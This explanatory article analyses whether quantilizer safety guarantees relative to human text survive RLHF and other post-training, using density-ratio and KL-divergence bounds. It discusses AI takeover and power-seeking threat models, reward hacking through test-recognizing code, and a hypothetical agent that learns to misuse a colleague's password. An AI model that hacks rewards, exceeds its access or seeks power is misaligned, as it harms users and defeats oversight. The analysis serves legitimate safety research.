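# Do safety guarantees stated relative to human text survive post-training?

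## Quantilizers, human-like plans and the stages of training

A quantilizer is a design for an artificial agent that picks at random among the better actions of a trusted probability distribution, called the base or reference distribution. A conventional agent would pick the single best action it can find. Jessica Taylor proposed the design in *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization* (2016), while she was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. The design guarantees that the agent's expected harm is at most a known multiple of the base distribution's expected harm.

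The idea can be applied to large language models, which developers first train to predict human writing. The models therefore sample from something like the distribution of what people write, including their plans. Some researchers argue that this makes them fairly safe, since human plans rarely end in someone seizing total power. But developers then train the models further, partly with methods that reward results, so a guarantee about human text may not cover the resulting models.

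### Maximizing an imperfect goal

Much of AI theory describes an agent by its utility function, a rule that scores outcomes, and assumes that the agent takes the action with the highest expected score. This is a problem when the function leaves out something its designers care about. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced Taylor's work, gives the example of an agent told to make money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash.

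Small versions of this failure are common, and *How Useful is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) collects several. A system trained on the racing game Coastrunners kept driving in a small circle to hit the same boost and never finished the race. Simulated creatures evolved for walking speed grew large legs and fell over. Others, trained to swim, got free energy from errors in the physics simulator.

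A stronger search makes the problem worse. Designers check a utility function against ordinary actions, and it may track their intentions well among those. But an action can also score highly because its score is mistakenly high, so the highest-scoring action may not be what they intended. The forum post *quantilal control for finite mdps* calls this Extremal Goodhart's Law: aggressively optimizing a proxy goal tends to lead outside the region where the proxy is useful.

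### The quantilizer and its bound

Take a base distribution D over actions, a utility function U and a fraction q between 0 and 1. Rank the actions by U. Keep the best ones until together they hold a share q of D's probability, and sample from that top slice in proportion to D. A 0.1-quantilizer therefore takes a random action from the best tenth. In symbols, the quantilizer's distribution Q is

Q(a) = D(a)/q for actions above the cut-off, and Q(a) = 0 for actions below it,

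with whatever probability is left over going to an action that straddles the line. At q = 1 the agent simply imitates D. As q shrinks towards zero it approaches a maximizer, though one that can only choose among actions to which D gives some probability.

The definition caps how far any action can rise:

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

The quantity Q(a)/D(a) is the density ratio, the number of times more likely an action is under the new policy than under the reference. For a quantilizer it never exceeds 1/q. Now let c(a) be the cost of an action, zero or positive, which nobody needs to know or to have written down. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

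expected cost under Q ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under D.

So the expected cost of a 0.1-quantilizer is at most ten times that of the base distribution, and the expected cost of a 0.01-quantilizer is at most a hundred times that. The derivation assumes that costs are never negative. Carey extends the theorems to other assumptions about the hidden part of the goal.

Suppose that a person in some job would take a catastrophic action once in a billion decisions. A 0.01-quantilizer over that person's actions would take it at most once in ten million decisions, and would reach that rate only if the utility function ranked the action in the top one percent. A maximizer would take the catastrophic action every time if that action scored highest.

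*when to use quantilization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, restates why the density ratio is the right thing to cap. If a strategy puts far more weight on some action than D does, an adversary can place all the hidden harm on that action. Among strategies that respect a given cap, quantilizing yields the most utility. No bound is possible for an action with zero probability under D, since any weight on it is infinitely more than D's.

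The guarantee is relative to the base distribution D, so it inherits every fault of D. MIRI lists two situations in which ordinary quantilizers behave poorly: repeated games, and settings where ordinary actions already tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Repetition is a problem because each choice can make an action up to 1/q times as likely, and these factors multiply. If a harm requires two particular actions in a row, two separate choices at q = 0.01 can make the pair 10,000 times as likely as under D. Quantilizers do have one advantage over agents that accept any action above some utility threshold. Such an agent might build a maximizer and hand the job to it, but a quantilizer seldom will, provided that building a maximizer is rare under D.

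### The argument from human-like plans

In the announcement, Taylor already suggests weighting actions by how likely a human is to perform them. A language model gives roughly this probability for anything people can write down. An engineer could sample a hundred plans from the model and keep the best. A given plan can be chosen only if it is among those hundred, so its probability rises at most a hundredfold, the same limit as for a 0.01-quantilizer.

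The choice of human plans matters because plans in general may be much more dangerous. Rob Bensinger's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (MIRI, April 2023) argues that carrying out a plan drawn at random from all writable plans, given only that it would achieve some superhumanly ambitious goal such as inventing a fast emulation of the human brain, would very probably kill everyone. His reasons are that such a hard task requires knowledge and capabilities that are dangerous in themselves, and that the plan is more likely to succeed if it also gathers resources and removes potential threats, since humans are both a resource and a potential threat.

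This rests on the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal. Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom made the best-known case for it, and Joseph Carlsmith has argued specifically that power is such a goal. The philosophers Dmitri Gallow and David Thorstad doubt that anyone has shown this about power. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) formalizes the thesis by drawing an agent's final goals at random. He finds some truth in it, but shows that an agent's options often cannot be ranked by power unless we know something about its goals. The thesis is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the case that worries the pessimists.

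Tarsney draws goals at random and Bensinger draws plans. Neither procedure resembles the way a language model produces a plan, and the argument from human-like plans depends on that difference, as some invented numbers show. Suppose one random writable plan in a trillion achieves the goal, and nearly all of those seize power. Dangerous plans are very rare under this base distribution, but a quantilizer needs q near one in a trillion to get a plan that works, and at that setting the bound permits near-certain disaster. Suppose instead that one human plan in a hundred achieves the goal and one in a billion is catastrophic. Then q = 0.01 is enough, and the risk is at most one in ten million. A good base distribution therefore contains many plans that work and few that do harm. However, humans succeed less often at more ambitious tasks, so q must be smaller for those tasks and the bound is weaker.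 *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), a mathematical study of power-seeking, covers, among other cases, quantilizers with a uniform base distribution, which gives human habits no special weight.

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, make the most direct case for human imitation. They observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they had such control. A system that did both would be an extremely poor imitation of any person, whereas an advanced imitator will probably imitate well. A takeover is therefore not human-typical, since it would be far less probable under a base distribution of human conduct than under a model that attempted it.

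The historical evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Nobody has won total control, but many people have sought a great deal of power, and rivals of similar ability stopped them. An imitator more capable than any person might get further with the same kind of attempt.

Bensinger holds that even systems trained to imitate humans remain dangerous if they become capable enough for his ambitious tasks, because a good predictor of people need not work like a person, just as a good model of clouds need not be a cloud. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had argued in 2008 that accurate prediction requires choosing what to think about, so a goal-directed process may arise inside the predictor and find that controlling humanity serves its goal. Cohen and Hutter reply that the choices of such a process have never had a visible effect outside the computation, so the simplest model that fits its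 experience covers only the computation and gives it no reason to try to influence the outside world. This is a decent reply to Yudkowsky's mechanism, but their conclusion applies only to imitation learners, and they say plainly that other types of AI do worry them.

Others extend the human-like case to the assistants that companies deploy. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, rejects the claim that training must produce power-seekers. He argues that models inherit a wide range of humanlike motivations, or "personas", from human writing, and believes that later training mostly selects among them. He still considers misalignment a real risk, partly because that writing includes power-hungry characters and science-fiction stories of AI rebellion. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) develop the same view at length in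 *The Persona Selection Model*, but are unsure how complete it is. *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, a forum post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), objects that human text contains no examples of a superintelligent AI, so a model that reinforcement learning has made superintelligent must extrapolate.

### How developers train a language model

In pretraining, developers give a model the opening of a document, such as a news article, code or a forum conversation, and adjust its parameters so that it assigns more probability to the text that follows. The resulting pretrained model is purely a predictor. To predict stories and arguments well, it has to represent the people in them. Marks and colleagues gave the pretrained version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, the start of a story in which a woman wants a former colleague to recommend her for a job that he is secretly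 pursuing. In the model's continuation, he writes her a lukewarm reference. Human-like plans therefore come with ordinary amounts of self-interest and deceit.

All later training is called post-training. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect conversations where an assistant responds well and train the model to predict the assistant's words. The model is still imitating text, but a much narrower body of it than before. That text may come from hired writers or from another language model. In the second case, it reflects human conduct only indirectly.

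Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes the objective. People mark which of two responses they prefer, and developers train a separate reward model to predict those judgments. They then adjust the language model so that its responses get higher scores from the reward model. A response that no person would write can get the maximum score, and the reward model is an imperfect utility function of the kind that Taylor's design was meant to guard against. Developers commonly add a penalty that grows as the model moves away from a fixed earlier model, called the anchor, which is often the product of supervised fine-tuning. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes the leading language models as reinforcement learners kept close to a purely predictive policy.

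Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the usual way to train reasoning, replaces the learned score with an automatic check. A program compares the model's final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or runs tests on the model's code. The model makes many attempts, and training raises the probability of those that pass. Each attempt is called a trajectory and includes all the reasoning, actions and observations in a response or episode. When the program checks only the result, the reward does not favour steps that a person would have taken.

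### KL divergence and the gap between distributions

RLHF penalizes Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. KL divergence is the logarithm of the density ratio, averaged over the new policy's outputs. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

An experiment by Marks and colleagues supplies a case with two outcomes. They wrote a message in which a user offers a model one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip: a dice problem for heads, a script for poisoning a city's water supply for tails. The text breaks off just before the result. The post-trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Its pretrained counterpart typically gave each about 50 percent across variants of the prompt. Rescaled to add up to one, the post-trained figures are 0.989 and 0.011, and the divergence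 from an even split is

0.989 × ln(0.989/0.5) + 0.011 × ln(0.011/0.5) ≈ 0.63 nats.

Here the shift is towards the harmless task, so a large divergence does not necessarily mean danger. A small divergence does not guarantee safety either. If training raised the probability of the catastrophe from one in a billion to one in a thousand and kept the relative probabilities of all other actions the same, the density ratio for the catastrophic action would be a million, but the KL divergence would be only about 0.013 nats. By contrast, a 0.01-quantilizer has a density ratio of at most 100 but a KL divergence of about 4.6 nats from its base distribution.

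Marks and colleagues expect that a massive increase in post-training would make models less similar to their pretrained versions. However, post-training grew substantially during 2025, and they noticed no decline in how well human-like personas predict behaviour. The argument from human-like plans bounds harm relative to human text, but a deployed model samples from the distribution produced by its last round of training. The bound therefore depends on how much more likely that training has made plans that people almost never carry out.

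## Rewriting the guarantee for a post-trained model

A developer can build a rough quantilizer today by sampling many answers from a post-trained model and picking at random among the best. Taylor's bound then limits the expected harm relative to that model. To get a guarantee relative to people, the developer also needs to know how much more likely the model is than people to produce each output.

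### A bound with two factors

Write H for the human reference distribution, P for the post-trained model's distribution, and Q for a quantilizer that samples from the top fraction q of P. Let M be the largest density ratio between the model and people, so that

P(a) ≤ M × H(a) for every output a.

Quantilizing raises any probability by at most a further factor of 1/q:

Q(a) ≤ P(a)/q ≤ (M/q) × H(a).

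Multiplying by costs and adding up, as before, gives

expected cost under Q ≤ (M/q) × expected cost under H.

If M = 1, post-training has changed nothing and the bound is Taylor's original one. If q = 1, users get ordinary samples from the model, as they do from most chatbots, and the expected cost is at most M times that of human text.

Suppose, as before, that a person would choose a catastrophic action once in a billion decisions and that a quantilizer has q = 0.01. If M = 1,000, the risk is at most one in ten thousand. If M = 10 million, the bound reaches one, so it no longer rules anything out.

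Strictly, M needs to cover only outputs that do some harm. Training can make a polite greeting a million times more likely at no risk. But the guarantee is supposed to cover harms that nobody has written down, so a developer must either limit the ratio everywhere or argue that some kinds of output are harmless. A model may also produce strings that no person would ever write, and for those the ratio is infinite. It helps to set aside a small exceptional set. If the model's outputs with a ratio above M have a total probability of ε, and a catastrophe has probability p under H, then

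probability of catastrophe under Q ≤ (M × p + ε)/q.

In the example, M × p is one in a million. Unless ε is about that small too, the exceptional outputs dominate the bound.

### What the human reference has to demonstrate

The bound holds only if the hidden part of the goal can never make things better. To relax this assumption, Carey splits true performance into the explicit reward the designer wrote down and an implicit reward the designer left out. He calls human demonstrations k-adequate if their average implicit reward is at least −k. The designer can therefore leave a mistake out of the explicit reward as long as the demonstrators rarely make it.

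If the implicit reward of an action can never exceed some ceiling c, quantilizing offers the best guarantee of any strategy. The implicit part then costs a quantilizer at most k/q + (1/q − 1)c. For a quantilizer over a post-trained model, the same proof works with M/q in place of 1/q, so the loss is at most

(M/q) × k + (M/q − 1) × c.

When there are no hidden benefits, c is zero and k plays the part of the human cost in the earlier bound.

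The guarantee fails without a ceiling on hidden benefits. If hidden losses have a limit but hidden benefits do not, the best guarantee comes from either copying people exactly or taking the action with the highest explicit reward. If neither has a limit, only exact copying has any guarantee. Any other strategy takes some action more often than people do and another less often. An adversary can attach a huge hidden harm to the first action and a matching hidden benefit to the second, so that the human average still looks fine. For example, an engineer might sometimes take a shortcut that causes damage and sometimes make an extra check that prevents it. A model that takes slightly more shortcuts and makes slightly fewer checks could do far worse than the engineer. Without either limit, even a tiny amount of post-training destroys the guarantee, however close M is to one. Anyone who relies on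 the M/q bound must therefore argue that the model will not lose some rare and valuable human habit.

Carey also tested quantilizers in three games:

- In Mountain Car, the agent should drive out of a valley quickly, but its explicit reward is its distance to the right.
- In Hopper, a simulated robot should hop forward without falling, but its explicit reward is how far it leans forward.
- In Video Pinball, the explicit reward is the game score, and the designer objects to a trick that traps the ball between two bumpers, where it bounces indefinitely.

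He trained the quantilizers to imitate the highest-scoring part of recorded human play, with q as low as 0.01. He compared them with an agent that imitated all of the play and a reinforcement learner that maximized the explicit reward. The reinforcement learner exploited the reward in every game: the car stayed on the right-hand hill, the robot leaned over and fell, and the ball stayed trapped. The quantilizers had better true performance than the reinforcement learner in all three games.

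The quantilizers did less well against plain imitation. The 0.01-quantilizer clearly beat it in Hopper, but the quantilizers were somewhat worse in the other two games. The Video Pinball result is awkward for the theory, because that game is the only one of the three whose hidden reward has an upper limit. One likely reason is that Carey's agents were neural networks trained on a few hundred to a few thousand recorded games, so they only approximated the quantilizer's distribution. Language models have the same problem. The exact top tenth of a model's answers has a density ratio of at most ten, but a network fine-tuned on those answers may generalize in a way that gives some other output a much higher ratio. Developers therefore need to know M for the network they deploy, and they can't work it out from the training recipe alone.

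### How selection raises M

Even so, the exact version of a recipe shows how quickly M can grow. Assume that the starting point is the human reference itself.

Best-of-n selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of n outputs, makes any output at most n times as likely as it was under the reference model. When scores have no ties, the exact ratio is n × F^(n−1), according to *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026), where F is the fraction of the reference model's outputs that score no higher. With n = 100, the best output becomes 100 times as likely, an output at the 99th percentile becomes about 37 times as likely, and a median output practically disappears. An estimator in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) uses the sharper limit (1 − (1 − ε)^n)/ε, where ε is the output's probability under the reference model and the numerator is the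 chance that it appears at least once in n draws. This limit is at most 2 for an output with probability one half, but close to n for the very rare outputs that matter for catastrophes.

Repeated selection can raise the ratio much further. A developer might keep the top tenth of a model's outputs, train a new model on them, and do this ten times. Each round multiplies the ratio by up to ten, so M can reach 10^10. If every round uses the same score, a one-in-a-billion action that ranks first has a probability of one after nine rounds. Each model stays within a factor of ten of the one before it, so a developer who treats the latest model as the trusted reference in each round would never notice the total increase. The same problem arises in a training pipeline where each stage is penalized for moving away from the previous stage's model.

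Developers also condition on success. They collect a model's attempts at a task, keep the successful ones and train the model on them. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, analyses this practice and lists the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 among the systems that use it. If the reference solves the task with probability p, conditioning divides the probability of each successful attempt by p and removes the failures, so M = 1/p. For a task that the reference solves once in a thousand attempts, each successful attempt becomes a thousand times as likely.

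Any method that makes the model always succeed incurs at least this factor. The resulting policy must place all its probability on outputs that had total probability p under the starting model, so the probability of at least one of them must rise by a factor of at least 1/p. *RL's Razor* (2025) proves a related result, that conditioning the starting model on success gives the smallest KL divergence from it of any policy that always succeeds. After a model has learned to do a task reliably, the remaining guarantee is therefore weaker if the task was harder for the starting model.

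The factor 1/p applies to every output that passes the check, including reward hacks, which get a high reward without doing what the designers wanted. A model might solve a programming task honestly once in 1,000 attempts and write code that merely recognizes the tests once in 10,000. After conditioning, hacks would make up 9 percent of its output. On a harder task, with an honest success rate of one in a million and the same hacking rate, they would make up 99 percent.

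Russo reaches a more reassuring conclusion. He proves that exact success conditioning never lowers the success rate, and that when it fails, it hardly changes the policy. In his example, two slot machines pay out 49.5 and 50.5 percent of the time, and the starting policy plays them equally often. Conditioning on a payout shifts the split only to 49.5 and 50.5 percent, which closes one percent of the gap to the best policy. But "success" here means whatever the check accepts, so the theorem does not cover hidden costs.

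He also considers checks that differ from the true objective. In a simulation with 100 slot machines, 99 pay 0.5 on average, with most payouts near zero or one, and the last reliably pays about 0.9. Conditioning on a fairly high payout favours the reliable machine, but conditioning on an extremely high payout favours the most erratic machines, and the average payout falls. A very demanding test can therefore select for luck, or for anything else that produces extreme scores.

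### Why a limit on KL divergence is weaker

Developers usually penalize KL divergence and rarely limit the density ratio directly. KL divergence can stay small even if a catastrophic action becomes far more likely. We can calculate exactly how much more likely the action can become under a given KL limit.

Take any event, such as an attempted takeover, with probability p under the reference and x under the new policy. Sorting all outputs into those that belong to the event and those that do not can only lower the divergence, so

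KL ≥ x ln(x/p) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − p)).

Splitting up the logarithms turns the right-hand side into three parts: x ln(1/p), a term (1 − x) ln(1/(1 − p)) that is never negative, and minus the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability x. That entropy is at most ln 2. Dropping the middle term and rearranging gives

x ≤ (KL + ln 2)/ln(1/p).

For a one-in-a-billion event, ln(1/p) is about 20.7, so with a divergence of 10 nats the new probability can be as high as 10.69/20.7, or about 52 percent. A policy can reach this figure by putting 52 percent of its probability on the event and keeping the relative probabilities of everything else unchanged.

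A cap of e^10 on the density ratio also keeps the KL divergence at or below 10 nats, but it is stricter. Since e^10 is about 22,000, the cap limits the probability of the same event to about 2 in 100,000.

Russo compares KL with the chi-squared divergence, which is the variance of the density ratio under the reference. Because chi-squared squares the ratio, it penalizes very large ratios much more heavily than KL, which uses the logarithm. He shows that an action with a small reference probability δ can reach a probability of order 1/ln(1/δ) under a fixed KL limit, but only of order √δ under a fixed chi-squared limit. The table gives the highest probability that a rare event can reach under a KL limit, a chi-squared limit and a cap on the ratio. Any policy that meets the ratio cap also meets the other two limits, and any policy that meets the chi-squared limit also meets the KL limit.

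| Probability under the reference | KL of at most 10 nats | Chi-squared of at most e^10 − 1 | Density ratio of at most e^10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 76% | 15% | 2.2% |
| One in a billion | 52% | 0.47% | 0.0022% |
| One in a trillion | 39% | 0.015% | 0.0000022% |

Making the event a million times rarer in the reference makes the risk a million times smaller under the ratio cap, but only halves it under the KL limit. A reference distribution of human conduct is valuable mainly because catastrophic acts are so rare in it, and a KL limit loses most of that value.

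The direction of the divergence also matters. Some reinforcement learning methods, including TRPO, average the divergence over the old policy's outputs instead of the new policy's. This discourages the new policy from dropping old behaviour but does little to stop it from adding new behaviour. With a limit of one nat in that direction, an event's probability can rise to 63 percent no matter how rare the event was under the old policy.

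In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) give an example with a real language model. They used an automated search to find token sequences that a reward model scores highly, where a token is a word or part of a word. The best sequence they found had a log probability of about −1,340 under the chat model Llama 2. They then considered a policy that copies Llama 2 for 99 percent of its responses and produces this sequence for the other one percent. Its KL divergence from Llama 2 is 13.35 nats, but it makes the sequence roughly 10^580 times as likely.

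### Is a KL penalty a more elegant quantilizer?

Some people interested in AI safety describe the KL penalty in RLHF as a more elegant form of quantilization, and say developers adopted it largely by accident because models produced gibberish without it. The comparison has some merit, since both methods make limited improvements to a trusted distribution and neither can choose an output that the distribution gives zero probability.

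In some cases the two give the same kind of protection. The best-of-n ratio, n × F^(n−1), solves a KL-penalized problem whose reward is the logarithm of the output's percentile, F. More generally, if the reward is bounded, the exact optimum under a KL penalty has a maximum density ratio that depends on the reward's range and the strength of the penalty. But that maximum can be huge when the penalty is weak, and real training may not reach the exact optimum.

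The problem is rare outputs, which are the reason for quantilizing. When hidden rewards have a ceiling, a strategy's worst-case guarantee depends on its largest density ratio. By this standard, the policy that produces the high-scoring sequence one percent of the time has a modest KL divergence but is no safer than a quantilizer with q = 10^−580.

Kwa and colleagues identify a second problem, which concerns usefulness. They divide the reward into true utility and error, and prove that when the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are not especially rare, a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence. For example, if an output has a mistaken reward of one million and a reference probability of one in a billion, raising that probability to one in 100,000 increases the average reward by about 10 and the KL divergence by less than 0.0001 nats. The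 true utility need not improve at all. But if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true utility, the optimal policy under a KL penalty does gain true utility as the penalty weakens.

They tested two open-source reward models and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed, which is encouraging for RLHF as it was practised then. But they doubt that errors are independent of quality and warn that future rewards could have heavier tails.

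Quantilizers have the usefulness problem too. Kwa and colleagues also study a policy that samples at random from outputs with a reward above some threshold, as a quantilizer does. If the error in the reward is sufficiently heavy-tailed, average true utility returns to that of the reference as the threshold rises, because almost every output above it scores that high through error. The cap on the density ratio still limits the harm. A KL penalty is a reasonable way to keep typical outputs sensible, but anyone who wants a quantilizer's safety guarantee from a KL-penalized model must separately show that no harmful output has a large density ratio.

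### Counting over whole trajectories

Harm usually comes from a whole response or episode, and the density ratio of a whole trajectory is the product of the ratios at each step. Small shifts at each token can therefore add up to a large one. If each token in a 2,000-token response is one percent more likely under the new policy than under the reference, the whole response is about 440 million times as likely. An agent's trajectory also contains observations, such as the output of a program it runs. In the same environment, each observation has the same probability under both policies given the earlier steps, so these probabilities cancel and only the model's own choices contribute to the ratio.

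KL divergences add up in a similar way. An average of 0.01 nats per token comes to 10 nats over a 1,000-token response, which is enough to raise the probability of an event from one in a billion to 52 percent. Using a published KL figure therefore requires knowing whether it is per token or per response. Averaging over prompts can also hide a large shift. An average of 10 nats over 1,000 prompts could mean no shift on 999 of them and 10,000 nats on the other.

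Choosing over whole episodes also avoids the problem with repeated games that MIRI pointed out. A quantilizer that picks from the top half of its options at each of 30 steps can make a particular sequence about a billion times as likely, but one that picks from the top half of complete episodes can at most double the sequence's probability.

Success conditioning has a subtler version of the problem. Russo warns against confusing the trajectories that succeeded with those a model produces after learning from them. Some successes depended on luck, which the model cannot copy. When a model only writes text, the two distributions are the same, because adding a given token to a given text always has the same result. When it acts in an unpredictable environment, they can differ greatly, and the 1/p limit may not hold.

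Suppose an agent's task requires an unusual command that the reference chooses one percent of the time. In half of cases the command finishes the job. In the other half a server fails, and the agent can succeed only by using a colleague's password, which the reference does one percent of the time. The reference succeeds with probability p, which is about 1/198. A developer then trains the agent to do in each situation what the successful attempts did. A review of this training data would find the password in only about one example in a hundred, but the trained agent always runs the command and always uses the password when the server fails. It therefore uses the password in half of all episodes, 10,000 times as often as the reference, although 1/p is only about 198.

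### Wordings and outcomes

Counting over whole trajectories also makes M very large for reasons unrelated to safety. People might phrase a polite refusal in 1,000 equally likely ways, while a post-trained model always uses the same one. The density ratio is then 1,000 and the KL divergence is 6.9 nats, but users still get a polite refusal. In a minimal case from *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026), two wordings complete a task equally well, and a coin flip that the model cannot observe determines which one its teacher uses. The model inevitably diverges from the teacher but performs the task just as well.

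If the cost depends only on the outcome, a developer can group the outputs that lead to the same outcome and compare the probabilities of the groups. The same derivation then gives a bound in which M is the largest ratio between the two probabilities of any outcome. This M is never larger than the M for exact wordings, because a group's ratio is a weighted average of its members' ratios. In the refusal example, M falls from 1,000 to one. The argument from human-like plans depends on this version of the bound, since a model may have a style that no person shares and still make the sort of plans people make.

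However, the outputs in a group must be similarly harmful. A group defined as "code that passes the tests" would contain both honest solutions and hacks, so a model could switch entirely from honest solutions to hacks without changing the group's probability. Someone therefore has to decide in advance which differences matter, and a guarantee meant to cover unknown harms loses some of its appeal.

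Small changes in what an agent does at each step can lead it into very different situations. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) therefore proposes penalizing the shift in the situations and actions that occur over time, instead of the usual penalty on the choice of action in each situation. In one test, a few automated cars help to regulate traffic among human drivers. Average speed is a good proxy for short journey times as long as everyone drives roughly as people do, but it stops being one when a reinforcement learner maximizes it. The proposed penalty improved true performance in this test and in tests on pandemic policy, blood glucose control and RLHF. The chi-squared version was usually less sensitive to penalty strength than the KL version.

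*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) is less encouraging about penalties of this type. In each of four small grid games, it compares a safe starting policy, a policy that hacks a flawed reward, and a policy trained on the true reward. It then checks whether any penalty strength would make the third policy score best. For one kind of policy, such a strength existed in all ten training runs of one game and in none of the runs of the other three. For another kind, it existed in at most six of the ten runs in any game. In many cases, a penalty strong enough to rule out the hack also ruled out the real improvement.

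## Measuring the shift from human feedback training

Developers set the strength of the KL penalty in RLHF with a single number, β. If training worked perfectly, β and the range of the reward alone would cap the density ratio between the trained model and its anchor. But real training is imperfect, and the anchor already differs from human text, so anyone who relies on the guarantee also has to measure the shift.

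### The objective and its exact optimum

RLHF searches for the policy π that maximizes

E_π[r(x)] − β × KL(π, π₀),

where r(x) is the reward model's score for output x, E_π is the average over the policy's outputs, and π₀ is the anchor. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, derive the exact solution:

π*(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z.

Here Z is the average of exp(r(x)/β) under the anchor, which makes the probabilities add up to one. The density ratio of an output is therefore exp(r(x)/β)/Z. If the reward always lies between r_min and r_max, Z is at least exp(r_min/β), so

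π*(x)/π₀(x) ≤ exp((r_max − r_min)/β).

Suppose rewards run from zero to one. With β = 0.1, the cap is e^10, which limits the probability of a one-in-a-billion catastrophe to about 2 in 100,000. Halving β to 0.05 squares the cap to e^20, about 485 million, and the probability of the same catastrophe could then reach 49 percent.

As with success conditioning, no ratio can also exceed 1/p, where p is the probability that the anchor produces a top-scoring output, because those outputs alone make Z at least p × exp(r_max/β). A weak penalty therefore does little harm if ordinary answers already get the top score.

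Both limits describe the exact optimum, which real training may not reach. A policy's shortfall from the best possible value of the objective equals β times its KL divergence from π*. With β = 0.1, a shortfall of only 0.01 puts the policy 0.1 nats from the optimum. That is enough to raise the probability of the catastrophe from 2 in 100,000 to 1.8 percent, about 800 times the cap, and a developer would hardly notice a difference of 0.01 on a training curve.

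Such a gap can arise in several ways. Developers stop training after a limited number of steps. The network may be unable to represent the optimum, as Korbak and colleagues point out. Training also estimates the penalty from sampled outputs, so it gets no direct signal about outputs that are never sampled. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the penalty excludes outputs the anchor can never produce. However, a language model normally gives every string at least a tiny probability.

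### RLHF as an update of a prior

The formula for π* has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the strength of new evidence. Korbak and colleagues treat the anchor as the prior and exp(r(x)/β) as the evidence, so that RLHF trains a network to approximate the resulting posterior. They start from the case without a penalty, where the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output. They call this distribution collapse and consider it a fault even if the reward is perfect, since a language model should produce varied text. Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), treats alignment in general as conditioning a pretrained model on evidence about what people prefer.

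This reading would suit a guarantee about human text. If the prior is human writing and the evidence is human approval, the trained model writes as people do when others approve of the result. A harmful plan stays rare unless its reward is much higher than that of ordinary outputs. The reading also separates a reward that doesn't reflect what people want from a network that doesn't match the posterior. The cap on the density ratio holds for any reward within the stated range, however wrong, so it covers the first failure but not the second.

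Alignment researchers disagree about whether a model should stay near its prior. Some see the penalty as a practical way to slow the policy's changes enough for the reward model to keep up, and would eventually like a model to choose whatever output it judges best. Others want to stay close to existing text because they doubt that human feedback on hard questions will ever be good enough to allow this. The guarantee would fail if the first group achieved its goal, because a policy that always gives one answer x makes it 1/π₀(x) times as likely as the anchor does, and this factor is extremely large for a long answer.

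*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that the posterior inherits the anchor's bias, so it does not match people's preferences even when the reward model is perfect. Suppose 70 percent of people prefer coffee to tea, the reward model captures this exactly, and the anchor suggests coffee 80 percent of the time. At β = 1, the optimum multiplies the two sets of odds and suggests coffee 90 percent of the time. At β = 0.1, it suggests tea only once in about 19,000 answers. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse. Their alternative penalty, which rewards varied output, reduced the divergence between Llama-2-7B and the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57.

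Preference collapse matters for safety because the quantilizer's bound depends on the model keeping people's rare but valuable habits. RLHF can remove a minority habit even when the reward model correctly reflects how many people favour it.

### Which model is the anchor

The anchor is usually a model that has undergone supervised fine-tuning. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, for example, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) started from GPT-3 models they had fine-tuned on human-written demonstrations. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fine-tuned model such as Alpaca-7B as the anchor in the first round and the previous round's checkpoint in later rounds. Alpaca's developers took its training examples from another language model, so even this first anchor was not a direct imitation of people.

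The penalty therefore limits only the last part of the model's shift from human text. Supervised fine-tuning has its own density ratio, which no β limits, and when RLHF runs in successive stages, their caps on the density ratio multiply. With rewards between zero and one, two stages at β = 0.1 have a combined cap of e^20, the same as a single stage at β = 0.05.

KL divergences are harder to combine across stages, because the total can be larger than the sum. Suppose one stage of training raises the probability of an event from one in a billion to one in a thousand, and the next raises it to one half. If everything else keeps its relative probability, the KL divergences for the two stages are 0.01 and 2.76 nats, but the divergence of the final model from the original is 9.67 nats. A developer who adds up the divergences for each stage can therefore seriously underestimate the shift.

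Some developers move the anchor deliberately. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) started from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. As training went on, the penalty came to dominate the loss and the policy stopped changing much, so the developers periodically replaced the anchor with a recent copy of the policy. If each round reaches its optimum with the same reward, k rounds produce π₀(x) × exp(k × r(x)/β), up to normalization, which is the optimum for a single round with β divided by k. Ten rounds at β = 0.1 therefore have a cap of e^100.

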